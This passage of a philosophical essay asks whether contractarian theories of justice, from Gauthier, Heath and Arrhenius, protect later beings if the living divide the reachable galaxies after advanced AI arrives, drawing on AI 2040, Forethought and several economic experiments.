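Gauthier does not think self-interest alone will hold the generations together. Replying to the philosopher Annette Baier, in a passage Sauvé quotes, he concedes that suckling children are parasites in market terms. He hopes that people will freely choose the emotional ties needed to support a continuing contract between generations, a hope similar to the one Hume's weaker species had to rely on.

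### Technical criticisms and a later restatement

Several philosophers doubt that Gauthier has refuted the sensible knave. Parfit (2001) objects to the step from rational dispositions to rational acts. On the usual view of self-interest, an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for the person who does it. Gauthier holds instead that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is best for the person to have, even when the act makes things worse for them. Ben, for example, may gain from becoming someone who always carries out his threats, because people who know this will give way. If somebody refuses anyway, and carrying out the threat would kill them both, it seems perverse to call the act rational because the disposition could be expected to benefit him.

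The objection also applies to agreements among present people. Suppose they all promise to leave half the galaxies untouched, and one of them later finds that she no longer needs anything from the others. If Parfit is right, self-interest gives her no reason to keep her promise.

A related dispute concerns which agreements a rational person will keep. Gauthier defends "narrow compliance", the disposition to keep only agreements that are close to fair, because people who accept any beneficial deal invite others to offer them bad ones. But someone who insists on fairness may lose a beneficial deal when the other side won't offer fairer terms. In *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, Koons (1994) proposes amending Gauthier's definition of narrow compliance to address a problem that Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman had found in it.

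Gauthier's rule resembles a bargaining solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975. An older solution by John Nash maximises the product of the parties' gains. When Ben could store only 50 units, Gauthier's rule gave Ann 67 and Ben 33, but Nash's gives them 50 each. Rationality alone does not obviously favour either result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar dispute over Gauthier's assumption that the bargainers are symmetrically placed. John Thrasher argues that contractarians are not entitled to this assumption, and Johanna Thoma defends it. Cara gains nothing from a change of rule, because Ann and Ben can still leave her out.

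A later being might gain if the parties to the bargain cared about her. Gauthier excludes such concern by letting the parties consider only preferences that don't involve each other's interests. The encyclopedia also describes Hubin's objection that real people, whose preferences are not so narrow, may be unwilling to comply with the result. But Susan Dimock warns that if concern for others counts, people can exploit those who have it. For example, if Ann wants to leave galaxies for later beings and Ben does not care, he can demand something in return for every galaxy he leaves alone.

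Gauthier revised the theory in 2013. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now describes the search for moral principles as one among rational cooperators, rather than as a bargain among maximisers. Rational cooperators don't want to waste any benefit that one of them could have without making another worse off. Gauthier divides each party's actual gain from cooperation by the largest gain that cooperation could give that party, and selects the outcome in which the smallest of these fractions is as large as possible. He calls this principle maximin proportionate gain. It gives the same results as before in the two cases in the table, since each person's proportionate gain is a half.

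What Cara receives under the new principle depends on whether she counts as a cooperator. The encyclopedia defines a party's largest possible gain as all the benefits of cooperation and does not mention a limit based on what that party contributes. If Cara counted as a party, she would receive a third of the 100 units. Gauthier would need a separate reason to leave her out, and the obvious one is still that Ann and Ben can produce just as much without her.

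## The case for letting the living divide the reachable universe

On Gauthier's theory, later beings get nothing from a bargain they don't contribute to. Present people still need a reason to divide the galaxies, since they could leave them alone. The best reason is that they might otherwise fight over the galaxies or race to claim them, and only the living can agree not to. Secure ownership would also let people use and trade what they hold, and anyone who cares about descendants could give them a share.

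### Stopping a race

Suppose Ann and Ben can both reach a region of unclaimed space worth 100 units. If they take their time, each gets 50. Either can spend 30 units on faster ships, and if only one does, that person takes 90 units and leaves 10 for the other. If both do, each still gets 50 but has spent 30. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben waits | Ben races |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann waits** | 50, 50 | 10, 60 |
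| **Ann races** | 60, 10 | 20, 20 |

Racing is better for each of them whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 20 each, as in the prisoner's dilemma over the cornfield. A division that both keep to would be worth 60 more units to them in total.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes how people in a real race might waste resources by burning up stars to send out more and more probes at speeds closer and closer to that of light. Forethought is unsure how much this would waste, because nobody knows whether a civilisation could quickly harvest most of a star's energy. In the worst case, the race would destroy much of what people were racing for, and the winners would be those who cared only about acquiring and consuming.

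Later beings cannot help to stop such a race, because they cannot offer to hold back in return for Ann or Ben doing the same. A trustee could speak for them, but would have only as much bargaining power as living people chose to give it.

However, Ann and Ben don't need to take everything to avoid the race. Any agreement that leaves each of them more than 20 units is better for both than racing, so they could set aside almost 60 for Cara. A defender of full division could reply that someone will always be tempted to take unowned space, whereas owners have a reason to guard what they own. This is a practical advantage of full division, but a small one if the same guards could protect a reserve.

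Any such agreement would be hard to enforce over cosmic distances. As Forethought points out, neighbouring galaxies might not learn of a conquest for millions of years, and might then prefer to strengthen their own defences. Enforcement therefore has to be local. The space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, quoted by Forethought, suggests that every probe sent to another star might carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would stop the new colony from seizing space that belongs to others. In Forethought's more detailed version, the nightwatchman would always be stronger than anyone in the colony and would let no probe leave without a copy of itself.

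Such guards would greatly strengthen premise 4 of the exclusion argument. If nightwatchmen enforced the original titles, later beings could not overturn the division however numerous or capable they became. But Forethought would let legitimate authorities update the rules, for instance after a universal vote, and would probably oppose nightwatchmen without strong guarantees that they would enforce only a narrow code.

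### What *AI 2040* proposes

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project expects would otherwise arrive in 2030. People then divide up space with the help of advanced AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team put this part in an epilogue and the supplement, rather than the main text, because they worried that a discussion of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

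Critics and commenters describe the scheme as giving everyone a claim to resources in space, which they may sell. One commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* puts each person's expected share at a ten-billionth of the total, or about two galaxies on Ord's figures. Since people can exchange these claims for assets on Earth, the rich can buy up other people's galaxies. The supplement considers making people wait before they sell, but calls this somewhat paternalistic. The epilogue also includes a plan to give 10% of the resources to people who behaved altruistically.

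The details are only illustrative. One of the scenario's authors said in the discussion that the team wanted to sketch a concrete solution, but in practice people by then should mostly leave such problems to the AIs.

Another participant defended the scheme by comparing it to religious toleration. People used to fight wars over religion, and each side thought it would be terrible to let the other win. Tolerating each other has worked better than most of the alternatives, and in space the obvious alternative is an all-out struggle over whose values spread. Hobbes could have accepted this argument almost unchanged, because each faction gives up its chance of winning everything to secure a share.

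Toleration among owners does not determine how they may treat those who live in their galaxies. A commenter imagined people keeping their claims in order to be worshipped by new forms of life. The scenario's rules against slavery and torture would give such beings something like the gentle usage that Hume thought we would owe to a weaker species, but would not give them any land.

### What a galaxy might cost

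An informal estimate puts the market price of an average galaxy at $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today. The upper figure assumes that all galaxies together are worth as much as everything people own, which was worth about $500 trillion in early 2026. Dividing that by 20 billion galaxies gives $25,000 each. Counting only the $260 trillion that people could readily invest gives $13,000.

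The lower figure is based on political risk. If the galaxies sold for less than 1% of the world's assets, whoever held power a thousand years later might declare the auction unfair and reverse the sales, or shoot down the owners' probes. The estimate therefore assumes that later beings may be able to harm the owners' interests, which the exclusion argument says they cannot do now. Buyers who expected this would pay less, and might prefer a settlement that later beings were more likely to accept.

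The estimate also assumes that ordinary people can invest in assets that grow as fast as the whole economy. If they cannot, the richest people or AIs may end up with so much of the world's wealth that few others can afford even one galaxy. *On owning galaxies* raises a more basic doubt about whether property rights will survive the AI transition.

Some investors reportedly take the prospect seriously. *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies* (Landymore, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI hedge fund, had told people at dinner parties for years that he planned to save up to buy galaxies. In July 2026 his fund nearly collapsed after losing more than two-thirds of its value. If present wealth bought permanent ownership, one year's stock market losses could affect who owned a galaxy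 for billions of years.

### Different routes to similar conclusions

None of these proposals depends on a mutual-advantage theory of justice. The AI Futures Project recommends what it thinks would go best. Alexander appeals to mutual gain, writing that powerful AI would create a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone, and he expects AIs with different values to settle their conflicts by economic bargaining. But someone can welcome a deal from which everyone gains without believing that those outside it have no claims. Forethought borrows Hobbes's war of all against all, but one of its main worries is that a rogue colony could create astronomical amounts of suffering, which would matter even if the victims had no bargaining power.

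The fullest defence of private property in space appeals to social welfare. Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* that markets under democratic government are likely to produce better long-term outcomes than any alternative. A contractarian can use their economics but would have to justify the division by the owners' gains alone, whereas Goldstein and Salib would also count gains to later beings.

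### Property and trade in space

Forethought and others fear that a country or company could use a temporary technological lead to grab resources nobody yet owns. Goldstein and Salib reply that the first division need not be final, because trade moves resources to the people who value them most. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. An owner who hoards a resource while waiting for a better price also encourages others to invent substitutes.

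Goldstein and Salib conclude that clear, individual, medium-sized bundles of property tend to work best, even if people acquire them on a first-come basis. Members of a group that owns something in common may overuse it and have little reason to improve it. When property is split into very many small pieces, anyone with a large project has to negotiate with every holder, and a single holder can block the project by demanding too much. For these reasons, they are sceptical about both common ownership of space and equal shares for everyone. Their reasoning does not settle whether two galaxies, with roughly 200 billion stars, would be a small bundle or a very large one.

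The comparison with oil only partly supports them. As they note, it took a government to break up Standard Oil. Substitutes for a particular fuel are also easier to find than substitutes for matter and energy in general, although better technology could let people do more with less of both.

Another objection is that owners of galaxies might have no reason to trade. Suppose that two owners each want as many resources as possible, value every additional unit equally and don't care when they get it. Any exchange that gives one of them more must give the other less, so the first division would be final. Goldstein and Salib reply that this treats the total as fixed. One civilisation might specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers, and both could gain by sharing the results. Faster ships would also reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range. Ord puts that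 loss at three galaxies a year, which is small next to a total of 20 billion, so most of the benefit would probably have to come from using resources more efficiently.

### Should people be allowed to sell their shares?

The liberty to sell has drawn some of the sharpest criticism of *AI 2040*. An essay from July 2026 grants that even the poorest people in the scenario would be rich by present standards, but objects to making the inequality permanent. A second mansion adds little to anyone's life, but a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and more energy can sustain a longer life. On this view, someone who owned one galaxy would die roughly a thousand times sooner than someone who owned a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be distributed when advanced AI arrived.

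The critic also thinks that the prospect of such a division would make people behave worse beforehand. If they expect to keep whatever they hold when advanced AI arrives, they have a reason to take reckless risks and to oppose safety measures that might delay their profits. The supplement acknowledges a similar danger. People who expect a division according to bargaining power will spend the transition competing for position, so the division could start a new race even though it is meant to prevent one.

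The critic would therefore forbid people to sell their shares, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, ordinary Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies. Most sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the wealth. Modern law already forbids the sale of some things, such as organs. Such a ban would block some trades that both sides wanted, but the critic expects that nearly everyone would find a use for their share, even if they only mined it and sent the output home. (The critic also suggests leaving most resources unallocated and releasing them in stages.)

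One commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* doubts that many people would sell their galaxies, because there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority. This is plausible if galaxies are expensive, since at $25,000 each, buying half of them would take half of everything people own. But a share of two and a half galaxies would then sell for $62,500, and about 40% of people have less than $10,000, according to the wealth data in *If the stars were given out today*. At $250 each, the same share would sell for only $625, but someone who needed money for medicine might still accept.

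If sales eventually made claims proportional to present wealth, the result would be extremely unequal. *If the stars were given out today* calculates that people with less than $10,000 would average about 3% of a galaxy, while the 26 people with more than $50 billion would average around five million galaxies.

A ban on sales would protect living people from selling their shares too cheaply, but it would leave later beings with no way to buy any. A strict ban on all transfers would even prevent gifts to children, unless the law made an exception. The people the critic wants to protect all receive a share in the initial division.

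### What trade offers to newcomers

Later beings can benefit from trade only once they exist, and by then they will have to trade with those who already own the resources. Suppose that Ann and Ben have divided 100 acres between them before Cara arrives. They can grow one unit an acre, and she can grow three. They all gain if she rents the land for between one and three units an acre. At a rent of two, she keeps one unit an acre, while Ann and Ben receive twice what they could grow. If she had owned the land from the start, she would have kept all three units per acre.

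Cara farms the land in both cases, so the outcomes are equally efficient. Goldstein and Salib use this reasoning, which they take from Coase, to argue that parties who can bargain easily will reach efficient outcomes however rights are first assigned. The initial assignment still determines who pays whom.

Competition also affects the rent. If only Cara has the skill and many owners want her as a tenant, the rent will fall towards one unit. This fits Goldstein and Salib's point that the owners of a resource have no monopoly on new ways to use it. But if thousands of equally skilled newcomers need land, they will bid the rent up towards three units. Digital minds may often be in this position, since people could copy them cheaply.

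Goldstein and Salib admit that asset prices reflect the preferences of people now in the market, who usually don't care about people in the distant future. Longer lives would only partly solve this problem. Selfish people who expected to live for thousands of years would still prefer investments whose benefits they could keep. But they would also have reason to support research, so even if those born later inherited no galaxies, they would inherit a great deal of knowledge.

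Democratic governments could tax the owners and share the proceeds, as Goldstein and Salib recommend, but newcomers would need political power to benefit reliably. Even the vote might not give digital minds enough power. Goldstein and Salib consider capping the share of votes that AIs hold, because anyone with enough computing power could produce huge numbers of loyal AI voters.

One of Goldstein and Salib's arguments for democracy relies on mutual advantage. It uses a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which the rich accept democracy because the poor might otherwise revolt. A promise to share wealth is not credible if the rich can withdraw it once the danger passes, but the right to vote is harder to take back. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the rich would lose this incentive if the risk of revolution fell to zero, though they think new weapons might increase that risk instead.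 If nightwatchmen could defeat any rebellion, owners would have much less reason to offer later beings a settlement.

### Relying on gifts

Owners could still be generous. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* argues that ordinary people would be fine even if a few oligarchs took everything. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so in the worst case each person might own a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, if the economy grew a hundredfold, charity and government would need to redistribute only 1% of wealth to keep people without investments as well off as they are now, and if it grew a millionfold, only 0.0001%. Americans currently redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

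This reasoning is reassuring for people already alive, but the required share rises with the number of recipients. If the population also grew a thousandfold, the required share would be 0.1% of the larger economy's wealth. If it grew a millionfold, wealth per person would be no higher than it is today, and generosity from a few owners would not be enough. Parents might provide for their own children, but a digital mind created to do a job might have no relative who owned anything.

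## The reply that overlapping generations protect those who come later

Later beings would not have to rely on the owners' generosity if the owners needed something from them. Gauthier thinks the living do need something from those who come later, so he rejects premise 3 of the exclusion argument. In a passage of *Morals by Agreement* that Arrhenius quotes, he points out that generations overlap, so everyone deals with both older and younger people. When people settle terms with their elders, they have to remember that they will need similar terms with their juniors, who will need similar terms with people younger still. Gauthier concludes that cooperation indirectly links the remotest past to the farthest future.

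Arrhenius illustrates this with a mother who wants her daughter to look after her in old age. The daughter will later depend on a younger relative, not yet born, who will help her only if he has £10,000 in the bank. If the mother does not set that money aside for him, the daughter will save for her own old age and spend nothing on her mother's. As long as other care would cost the mother more than £10,000, she does better to put the money aside. The relative can therefore, in a sense, punish the mother even if she dies before he is born.

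### Heath's repeated game

Sauvé objected that saving between generations could never get started. The philosopher Joseph Heath replied in *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* (1997) that the generations are playing a repeated game, in which people can respond later to what others do now. He thinks contemporaries are playing one too, which would make Gauthier's special disposition to cooperate unnecessary.

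Arrhenius presents a simplified version of Heath's model, using the cornfield from the earlier example but with four people. Each lives for eighty years. Every twenty years the oldest dies and a new person is born, and in each twenty-year period everyone decides whether to work or shirk. As before, if *x* people work, each worker gets 2*x* units of corn and each shirker gets 2*x* + 3, so in any single period a person gets more corn by shirking.

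Heath calls his solution a trigger strategy. People work in every period except their last, when they shirk because nobody can punish them afterwards. If anyone shirks before their last period, everyone shirks from then on. When everyone follows it, three of the four people work in each period and get 6 units each, while the oldest gets 9. Over a lifetime, each person receives 6 + 6 + 6 + 9 = 27 units.

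Someone who shirks in their first period gets 7 units, because only two people are then working. Cooperation then collapses, and they get 3 in each remaining period, for a total of 16. Waiting until the third period to shirk would bring 22, still less than 27. Nobody can gain by being the only one to abandon the strategy, so cooperation can continue indefinitely even among people who don't care about one another.

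Now suppose that the people alive in period 1 can use a fertiliser that raises each worker's payoff from 2*x* to 3*x* for that period but kills the soil from period 5 onwards. Nobody will work in period 5, since there will be no corn to grow. In period 4, people will therefore be unable to punish shirkers by withholding future cooperation, so nobody will work then either. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to periods 3, 2 and 1. Cooperation would therefore collapse as soon as people used the fertiliser, leaving them with 3 units each instead of the 9 or 12 they had hoped for. They would do better to commit themselves to not using the fertiliser.

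Heath concludes that every generation has an effective threat against all the generations before it, because the prospect of its refusal would end their cooperation too. His argument relies only on the self-interest of the living and on the assumption that later people will act rationally, and he stresses that it assumes no duty to posterity. He therefore thinks it avoids Parfit's non-identity problem, which arises because a policy may affect who is born. People who inherit a depleted world might never have existed under a different policy, so it is hard for them to claim that depletion made them worse off.

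Heath sees the Canada Pension Plan as a real case of such a collapse. Baby boomers had contributed so little that the plan would have transferred a massive amount of wealth to them from younger people. Many boomers came to expect that younger people would refuse to pay, so some wanted to leave the plan themselves. The prospect of a later refusal affected older people's behaviour, as Heath's argument implies it would, but it had not stopped them from contributing too little earlier.

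### Depletion that later people would not punish

Arrhenius doubts that backward induction is reliable enough to support a theory of justice. Backward induction requires people to be extremely rational and extremely confident that others are too. It can also lead to absurd conclusions. If a professor announces a surprise examination for next week, students can reason that it cannot be on Friday, because by Friday morning they would expect it. With Friday excluded, it cannot be on Thursday either, and the same reasoning rules out every other day. Yet students know that professors can set surprise examinations.

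The argument faces a further difficulty over very long periods, because the stars will eventually burn out and strict backward induction would seem to make cooperation irrational today. Heath can answer that cooperation does not require the game to last for ever, provided that people are uncertain when it will end. But people who deplete a resource such as soil may also be uncertain when it will run out, so by the same reasoning their cooperation may continue while they ruin it.

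Even if backward induction works, it rules out only depletion that makes all later cooperation pointless. Arrhenius gives an example in which the fertiliser again raises the workers' payoff to 3*x* in period 1 and kills the soil in period 5, but the soil recovers in period 6. The table shows what the four people alive in each period receive, from oldest to youngest.

| Period | Without fertiliser | With fertiliser |
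|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 12, 9, 9, 9 |
| 2 | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 9, 6, 6, 6 |
| 3 | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 9, 6, 6, 6 |
| 4 | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 7, 7, 4, 4 |
| 5 | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| 6 | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 9, 6, 6, 6 |

In period 4 the two oldest people shirk, because neither will live to see another good harvest. The two youngest keep working because they will still be alive when the soil recovers. The youngest gets 4 + 3 + 6 + 9 = 22 units over a lifetime by following the strategy, compared with 14 for shirking in period 4. The second youngest also gets 22, compared with 17 for shirking. So neither of the two youngest has any reason to carry out the threat that was supposed to deter the people in period 1.

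Those four people together gain 10 units over the rest of their lives, while the next four people born lose 18. The people alive in period 6 can then use the fertiliser again, and others can repeat this for ever. Arrhenius calculates that if *g* generations are alive at the same time, harm lasting up to *g* − 2 generations will go unpunished. That is two generations in this example and six in Heath's own model, where eight generations overlap. The limit depends on how one divides people into generations, and Arrhenius asks how anyone could do this non-arbitrarily.

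In another example, the fertiliser permanently impoverishes the soil without killing it. From period 5 onwards, cooperation gives people only slightly more than the 3 units they would get without it. Later people are much poorer than they might have been, but they still do better by cooperating, so earlier people have no reason to fear that later people will refuse.

Damage to the state of nature weakens later people's position further. Arrhenius points out that Gauthier can treat what people would have without cooperation as fixed because he considers a single bargain. But over several generations people can change it, for example by leaving fewer fish in the river and less game in the forest. Suppose that from period 5 onwards cooperation yields 1 unit and the state of nature yields nothing. Later people will still cooperate, perhaps because they would otherwise starve, even though they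 get less than their ancestors could have had without cooperating. This policy does not count as depletion on Heath's definition, which requires the benefits of cooperation to fall below what people could get in the state of nature.

Heath acknowledges that backward induction leaves many arrangements open, including wasteful ones. To choose among them, he proposes an imaginary bargain in which earlier and later generations share the surplus roughly equally. Since game theory does not determine which policies later people should find acceptable, he writes that the theorist is "free, quite literally, to make something up". He also argues that people with Gauthier's disposition of narrow compliance would reject any unfair policy, even one that left them better off than they would be in the state of nature.

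Arrhenius replies that it would be irrational for later people to turn down an arrangement that benefits them. He also asks why Heath should appeal to self-interest at all if the imaginary bargain makes the result fair. Heath's best answer is probably that people who are known to refuse unfair terms get better ones, as Hobbes observed about those who insist on equality. But present people would have to expect later people to refuse unfair terms, and could try to bring up or design successors who would accept them.

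### Pensions and indirect reciprocity

Heath returned to the subject in a 2013 paper, *The Structure of Intergenerational Cooperation*, this time illustrating his model with pay-as-you-go pensions. Workers in such a scheme support current retirees and expect younger workers to support them when they retire. This is indirect reciprocity, because people need not be repaid by those they helped. It offers a way around the non-reciprocity problem, which is that later people can neither repay nor punish earlier ones.

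Heath (2025) argues in *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation* that private savings also depend on this kind of cooperation. Someone who retires with money in the bank has a claim on goods and services, such as food and medical care, that younger people will have to produce. Younger people could cheat them by letting inflation destroy the value of that money. Heath estimates that people in developed countries give up only about 20% of their earnings while working and can then live for another 18 years on average without working. Few could do this by stockpiling goods, because food spoils and people steal.

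Heath distinguishes this system from the insurance that pensions provide. An annuity pays people until they die, so those who die early subsidise members of their own generation who live longer. A pool that protects savers from a bad year on the stock market also shares risk mostly among people of similar ages. So some of what makes a pension attractive gives older people no reason to care about what younger people will accept.

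Merten Reglitz (2016), in *The Practice-Independence of Intergenerational Justice*, argues that indirect reciprocity may be unstable and gives the wrong reasons for our duties to later people. Reglitz also argues that a theory based on reciprocity cannot account for everything we should leave them, such as natural resources and the atmosphere. The last objection applies directly to the cosmic endowment, since a pension scheme shares out what workers produce and nobody produced the galaxies. The old must offer the young good enough terms to keep them working, but those terms need not include a share of the galaxies.

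### Why Gardiner thinks the problem is worse than a prisoner's dilemma

Gardiner (2006), in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, which is mainly about climate change, describes what he calls the Pure Intergenerational Problem to show how hard the problem would be if generations did not overlap. Each generation decides whether to restrict its pollution and leaves most of the consequences to its successors. Almost every generation would rather all generations restricted pollution than none did. But when a generation's turn comes, it does better by polluting, whatever the others do.

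In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but here the first generation does not. It suffers from no predecessors' pollution, so by cooperating it would make a sacrifice and gain nothing. If it refuses, the next generation has no reason to cooperate either, and the same is true of each generation after that.

Generations that never coexist also lack the remedies available to contemporaries, who can set up a system of penalties or rely on wider dealings, such as trade, to keep one another cooperating. Gardiner adds that separate countries could in principle unite, whereas people who live at different times can at best act as if they were united.

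Gardiner accepts that overlap complicates this picture but denies that it solves the basic problem. Arrhenius's examples support him, since the people in the cornfield overlap and can still harm their successors with impunity. Harm can also pass down through generations. Gardiner imagines an early generation putting a later one in such danger that the later one has to burn more fossil fuel to protect itself, even though this endangers people who come after it.

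A generation may also solve its own problem without solving the one it creates for others. Gardiner points out that the usual analysis of climate change as a tragedy of the commons assumes that countries represent their citizens forever, but governments may care mainly about citizens who are alive now. An agreement that suited those citizens would probably restrict emissions much less than one that considered later generations. A treaty to prevent a race for the galaxies could have the same defect. Everyone alive now would gain from it, so their agreement would be little evidence that they had considered anyone else.

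Dividing the galaxies permanently would differ from polluting because only the people who made the division would ever have a say in it. Every generation has to decide how much to pollute, so a later one can still change course.

### Experiments with people who cannot reciprocate

Some experiments have tested what people do when later groups have no power over them. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) gave groups of five people a common pool of 100 units, from which each person could take between 0 and 20. If the group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. Each group had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so the expected length of a game was five groups.

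When people decided individually, 68% of them took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but in most groups a minority took much more than their share and exhausted the resource. Of the 18 games that continued to a second group, only four still had a full pool. Two still had a full pool for the third group, and none did for the fourth.

The experimenters then ran 20 games in which each group voted on how much to take, and everyone received the median vote. If three people voted for 10 units and two voted for 20, all five got 10. Every group in all 20 games preserved the pool. Voting prevented a greedy minority from taking more and reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did. The share of participants who chose 10 units or fewer rose to 88%.

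Voting worked much less well when it bound only three of the five people in each group and left the other two free to take what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the participants' decisions to simulate 15 successive groups. The resource survived in 84% of simulations when the vote bound everyone, but in only 1.5% when it bound three people. An agreement to leave galaxies for later beings might likewise fail if a few people who could reach them were not bound by it.

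Later groups could do nothing to earlier ones, so the successful groups were not protecting themselves against retaliation. Purely selfish people would have voted to exhaust the pool. The experiment therefore suggests that many people will sacrifice something for strangers who come later, and that a binding vote helps them do it. It does not support Gauthier's claim that mutual advantage would lead them to the same result. The groups also risked only modest sums, and people might be less generous if they had to give up something as large as a galaxy's resources.

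Other researchers have tried giving later people a representative. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) put 180 Japanese students into 12 chains of five three-person groups. Each group had up to ten minutes to choose between two options and decide how to share the money. The first group in each chain chose between 3,600 yen and 2,700 yen. Taking the larger sum reduced both options for the next group by 900 yen, while taking the smaller one left them unchanged. Every later group faced the same kind of choice.

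In seven of the chains, the experimenters asked one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow. This person was still paid from the current group's money, so they had the same financial interests as the other members. Groups with a representative chose the sustainable option 60% of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28% (7 of 25) for groups without one. The representatives seem to have influenced the other members. By the end of the discussion, 54% of the other members favoured the sustainable option, compared with 28% of members of groups without a representative.

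The effect was clearest in groups where at least one of the three members had scored on a questionnaire as less concerned about other people. Of these groups, 13 of the 21 with a representative chose the sustainable option, compared with none of the nine without one. When all three members scored as concerned about others, about half of the groups chose it, whether or not they had a representative.

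Kamijo and colleagues warn that Japanese students may have felt unusually strong pressure to do what their professors seemed to want. Participants could also see members of later groups in the waiting room, unlike people who have not been born. The study was small, and even with representatives only one chain out of seven chose the sustainable option all five times. A representative who makes each generation more likely to choose sustainably may still not protect a resource that any one generation can take permanently.

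The approach belongs to a programme called Future Design, which *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes* credits to Tatsuyoshi Saijo, one of the experimenters. A representative gives later people a voice in the discussion but no power to reward or punish the living, who lose nothing if they ignore the representative.

### Would the chain hold in the AI transition?

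Gauthier's chain depends on older people needing younger ones. In Arrhenius's example, the mother sets aside £10,000 because replacing her daughter's care would cost more. If a robot could look after her for £1,000, she would have no selfish reason to leave the younger relative anything. AI that can do nearly all human work would create many situations like this.

The same change would undermine the threat in the cornfield. People keep working there because 3 units a period are worth less than a share of the joint harvest. Suppose that machines gave each person 7 units a period without anyone else's help, and did nothing to increase the joint harvest. A lifetime without cooperation would then bring 28 units, one more than a lifetime under the trigger strategy. (Automation may also weaken the bargaining position of many people who are already alive.)

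Heath's account of retirement leads to a similar conclusion. Because savers cannot store most of what they will need, they now depend on younger people to produce it. Someone who owned robots, power plants and raw materials would have a continuing supply of goods without younger people's labour. Younger people could no longer threaten to stop producing what the owner consumed, though they might still refuse to respect the owner's property.

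The machines might restore the chain if some of them were later beings with interests of their own, because owners would then depend on workers who came into existence after the division. But workers gain bargaining power from their labour only if they can withhold it, so the owners would have a strong incentive to create workers who could not or would not refuse to work.

Younger people could also threaten to fight. Heath holds that once people have settled on a cooperative arrangement, it determines what is rational for every generation, so nobody will renegotiate it. Weikard disagrees, because a new generation has never consented to the arrangement and can threaten to return to anarchy. In his model, the first generation acquires almost everything before the second arrives. The two generations avoid a fight by dividing what is left according to their bargaining power.

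Overlap protects later people less than it seems to, because the first generation can foresee the renegotiation and use up more of the resources beforehand. Weikard concludes, paradoxically, that the first generation saves most when the second has no bargaining power, because the first then keeps all the savings. This result depends on people's preferences. If the first generation values every doubling of consumption equally and does not discount the future, it will use half of the resources in the first period, whatever share of the rest it expects to keep.

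Owners could not use up the galaxies in this way, because reaching even half of them would take about 30 billion years. This helps later beings, who could arrive while almost everything is still intact. But owners who expected a challenge could use the time before then to make their titles harder to overturn, for instance by sending out nightwatchmen.

A single division would cause further trouble for the chain. Suppose it included everyone alive on a certain day, even newborns. Ordinarily, those newborns would grow old and need good terms with people born after them. Here they would grow up owning galaxies, while a child born the next day would own nothing. If the owners' machines could meet all their needs, the chain would end with the youngest person included in the division.

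Even if the owners still wanted some help from newcomers, they could offer very poor terms. With no land to fall back on, the newcomers would be in much the same position as the people in Arrhenius's damaged state of nature. Cooperation would still produce a surplus, so the owners would have no reason, on Heath's backward induction, to expect it to collapse.

A slower division would make the chain of overlapping generations more likely to protect later people. If people allocated the galaxies in stages over many centuries, each generation would reach adulthood while some galaxies were still unallocated. Its members could refuse to support the next stage unless they received a share, and older people could not ignore that threat as long as they needed the support.

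If people lived much longer and expected to live alongside hundreds of later generations, they would have more to gain from good relations with those generations, provided that they still needed their cooperation. But on Arrhenius's formula, they could also do longer-lasting harm without giving anyone a self-interested reason to stop cooperating. If a hundred generations were alive at once, such harm could continue for 98 generations.

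## Whether later people give something back to the living

The chain between generations weakens once older people can do without younger people's labour. Some philosophers think later people also benefit the living even before they are born. If so, premise 3 of the exclusion argument is false, because beings who do not yet exist can already improve other people's prospects. Others argue that people can repay a debt to the past by giving to the future.

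### Customers who have not been born

Fausto Corvino defended the first view in the journal *Economics & Philosophy* in 2023, arguing that much economic activity today makes sense only if people expect others to continue it after them. Companies invest in research partly to sell products to customers who do not yet exist, and governments borrow on the assumption that future taxpayers will repay. In Corvino's view, people who had not yet been born helped to pay the workers who built the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France. The project cost £9.5 billion and employed more than 15,000 workers, and lenders put up 80% of the money. The company behind it was founded in 1986 and did not pay a dividend until 2009. Investors could accept the long wait because the company had the right to run the tunnel for 55 years, later extended to 99, and they expected people to use it throughout.

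Corvino extends the argument to people whom nobody now alive will meet. Suppose astronomers discover that the sun will explode in 2100. By 2070, people will struggle to get long-term credit, so they will have less reason to honour the debts they have inherited. An investor in 2040 can foresee this and may spend her money instead of buying a bond. People living decades before 2100 would therefore be worse off because nobody would live after it.

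Corvino concludes that the living and the unborn can cooperate to their mutual advantage, and that justice requires the living to guarantee "transgenerational sufficiency". This is the lowest level of welfare at which the living can reasonably expect later people to be able to continue their projects. Corvino doesn't ask for equality, because self-interested people gain nothing by giving more once their projects are safe. The duty also lapses if it burdens the living more than it benefits them.

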